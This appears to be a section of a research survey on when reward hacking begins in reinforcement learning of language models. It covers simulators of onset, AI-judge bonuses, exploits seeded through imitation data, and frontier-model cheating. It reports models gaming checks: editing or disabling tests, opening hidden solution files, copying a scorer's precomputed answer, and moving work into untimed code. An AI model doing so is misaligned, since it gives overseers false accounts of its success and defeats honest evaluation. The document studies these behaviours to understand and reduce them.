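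Growth also depends on what else the reward can distinguish. If all the answers get the same mark for the real task, training can reinforce only what earns the bonus. In the "silver" experiments, the answers had to meet a list of writing constraints. When the model earned credit only for meeting every constraint, which it almost never did, "silver" appeared in half of the answers by step 38. This took 47 or 51 steps when nearly every answer earned full credit, and 58 or 77 when the model could improve gradually at the real task.

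### Simulating a training run

*SimHack* replaces the constant factor with one learned from real training runs. It uses a dataset of 325 runs under 33 training settings, with more than 19 million outputs. In these runs, language models with 0.6 billion or 4 billion parameters learned to solve programming problems. Most of the runs had a loophole that let the model write its own test function and earn full reward by passing it. In the rest, code had to pass only the examples shown in the problem to earn full reward. *SimHack* defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled outputs are hacks.

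A higher starting rate did not always mean an earlier onset. In the runs with visible examples, most early outputs that passed only those examples were ordinary failed attempts. Code that hard-coded the expected answers was much rarer at first, but it later became dominant.

The simulator does not run a language model. For each programming problem, it tracks three probabilities: that an output is correct, a hack or something else. It works as follows:

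1. Sample many outputs from the untrained policy and use them to estimate the starting probabilities for every problem.
2. Choose the problems for the next training step in the order that the planned run would use.
3. Draw outcomes for those problems at random from the current probabilities.
4. Compare each outcome's reward with the average for the same problem, and divide by the spread of those rewards.
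5. Use these comparisons to shift the log-odds of correct answers and hacks on every problem, including those not drawn in this step, then convert back to probabilities.
6. Repeat from the second step until the planned run would end.

The size of each shift depends on the learning rate and on coefficients that describe how strongly success or hacking on one problem spreads to others. The researchers fit these coefficients so that the simulated probabilities match what happened at each step of a few reference runs. Because the draws are random, they simulate each planned run 100 times to get a distribution of onset times.

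In the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted the median onset for the larger one under eight training settings. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, and the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the settings was 0.85. Using five real runs of each setting to predict five others gave an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. The simulator can predict better than real runs because onset varies so much by chance that the median of five runs is unreliable.

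One of the eight settings had an error of exactly zero. The researchers record onset at the last step for any run that never reaches it, so hacking probably never took over in that setting. Without that setting, the average error is 12.9%.

Simulation also takes little compute. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model, so excluding the initial sampling, the method starts to save compute after about three candidate settings.

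The researchers also used the simulator to help choose the order of the training problems. The four hand-designed orders they selected delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders. Before onset, models trained on these orders also wrote slightly more correct code. Starting with easy problems made onset earlier, possibly because once only hard problems were left, there were fewer correct answers to compete with the hacks. Generating more outputs per problem also made onset earlier, as one would expect if a model must produce a rare exploit before training can reinforce it.

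These forecasts require reference runs on the same pool of problems and a detector that labels each output as a hack or not. A developer who knows about an exploit but can't remove it could use the forecasts to decide how long to train. The forecasts can't predict exploits that nobody has noticed or that haven't appeared in any reference run.

### Onset when an AI judge gives the reward

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that when reward hacking began depended heavily on what the judge wrongly rewarded. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following and health questions. One AI judge graded the answers against a rubric, and a second gave a bonus to answers with a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They counted hacking as having begun at the step when the bonus had visibly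 raised the average reward and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers.

The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means the feature was more common in bad answers.

| Questions | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
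| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Features that went with bad answers took longer to spread, presumably because the rubric score discouraged them while the bonus encouraged them. In the growth model, this corresponds to a smaller s. But six runs can't separate the effect of bad answers from the effect of rarity. Wang and colleagues suspect that rarity is why two other combinations of question and feature showed no hacking.

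Growth after onset also varied. The three-part format spread gradually, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of the top-scoring answers regardless of the size of the bonus, while the other features surged soon after onset. When the researchers asked the untrained model to produce each pattern, it managed the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. An exploit can therefore spread slowly because the model is not yet good at it, even when the reward is large.

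### Discovery without training

A model can also suddenly start exploiting a loophole without any change to its weights. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave language models text games and a mock file system with planted exploits, such as a hidden file containing the solution. Software recorded whether a model used an exploit, so no judge had to decide what counted as a hack.

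In one experiment, each model played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they first opened the solution file. After that, they opened it in almost every game. Two other models never opened the file.

A single discovery, held in memory, can take a model from never cheating to cheating in almost every game, and the growth model does not account for this. If outputs like these appear during reinforcement learning, training will start from a much higher share of hacks than you would expect from testing the model on isolated games.

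### Exploits seeded before reinforcement learning

A model can also learn the exploit in earlier training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file and a second file tests it, but the model can edit both. A hack is an answer that passes the test without solving the original puzzle.

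When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models, only two learned to hack. For the other six, they then added an earlier training step, in which the models learned to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these were hacks. The researchers had kept only solutions that passed the test, which is a common way to filter such data, but hacks pass the test by definition.

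After this training, the models still almost never hacked. But once reinforcement learning began, several started to hack within 100 steps, and one with 7 billion parameters eventually hacked on 96% of puzzles. It disabled the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. A model that had discovered hacking without any examples changed the target number instead. Llama 3.1 8B's hacking rate stayed near zero even after it had seen the examples.

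Khalifa and colleagues also trained three small models on 2,000 solutions each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. More hacks generally led to earlier onset. One model reached a hacking rate of about 80% whatever the mixture, which fits the growth model, where the starting share affects only the timing. The other two do not fit it: Qwen2.5-3B, for instance, levelled off at about 19% after training on the 5% mixture and at 45% to 52% after the 10% and 20% mixtures. A growth model with a constant factor predicts that every exploit eventually takes over completely.

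### Do more capable models reach divergence sooner?

Reports on frontier models, the most capable at a given time, mostly measure how often a finished model cheats on tests. They don't give the training step at which the model learned to cheat, so they are only indirect evidence about when cheating begins.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests of OpenAI's o3 by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. Cheating was over 43 times as common in a second set, where the model could see the whole scoring program, and o3 cheated in every run of one task there. In one case, o3 searched the computer's memory for the scorer's precalculated answer and returned it. METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more than earlier models, but had not measured this.

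An agent in a traffic simulator has no model of what its designers want, but a lack of understanding doesn't explain cases like o3's. When METR asked o3 whether its plan to copy the scorer's answer matched the user's intention, it answered no all ten times.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating was treated, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Newer models also find new exploits. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that when the model had to speed up a program, it once moved the work into a part that was not timed.

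Comparisons across many models show a weaker link between capability and cheating. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested sometimes attempted to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, but the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. The institute concluded that training methods matter a great deal. In the benchmark by Roth and colleagues, the hacking rate and the share of games won without hacking have a correlation of 0.33 across 12 models, which drops to 0.08 without the weakest model.

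Training experiments don't show that divergence starts earlier in larger models either. In Prime Intellect's runs without a special instruction, "silver" began rising sharply at step 64 in a 1-billion-parameter model and at step 66 in one with 3 billion. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found large differences between model families. Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack unless researchers asked them to look for exploits. In Gao and colleagues' reward model experiments, policy size hardly affected the turning point.

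Greater capability therefore seems to make more exploits possible, but there is little evidence that it consistently makes hacking start earlier. It can also reduce the incentive to cheat on a given task, because a model that can solve the task honestly gains less from a hack. When Roth and colleagues made the same games harder, most models hacked more. Developers tend to give stronger models harder tasks, which could cancel this benefit, and the results also become harder to check. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance.
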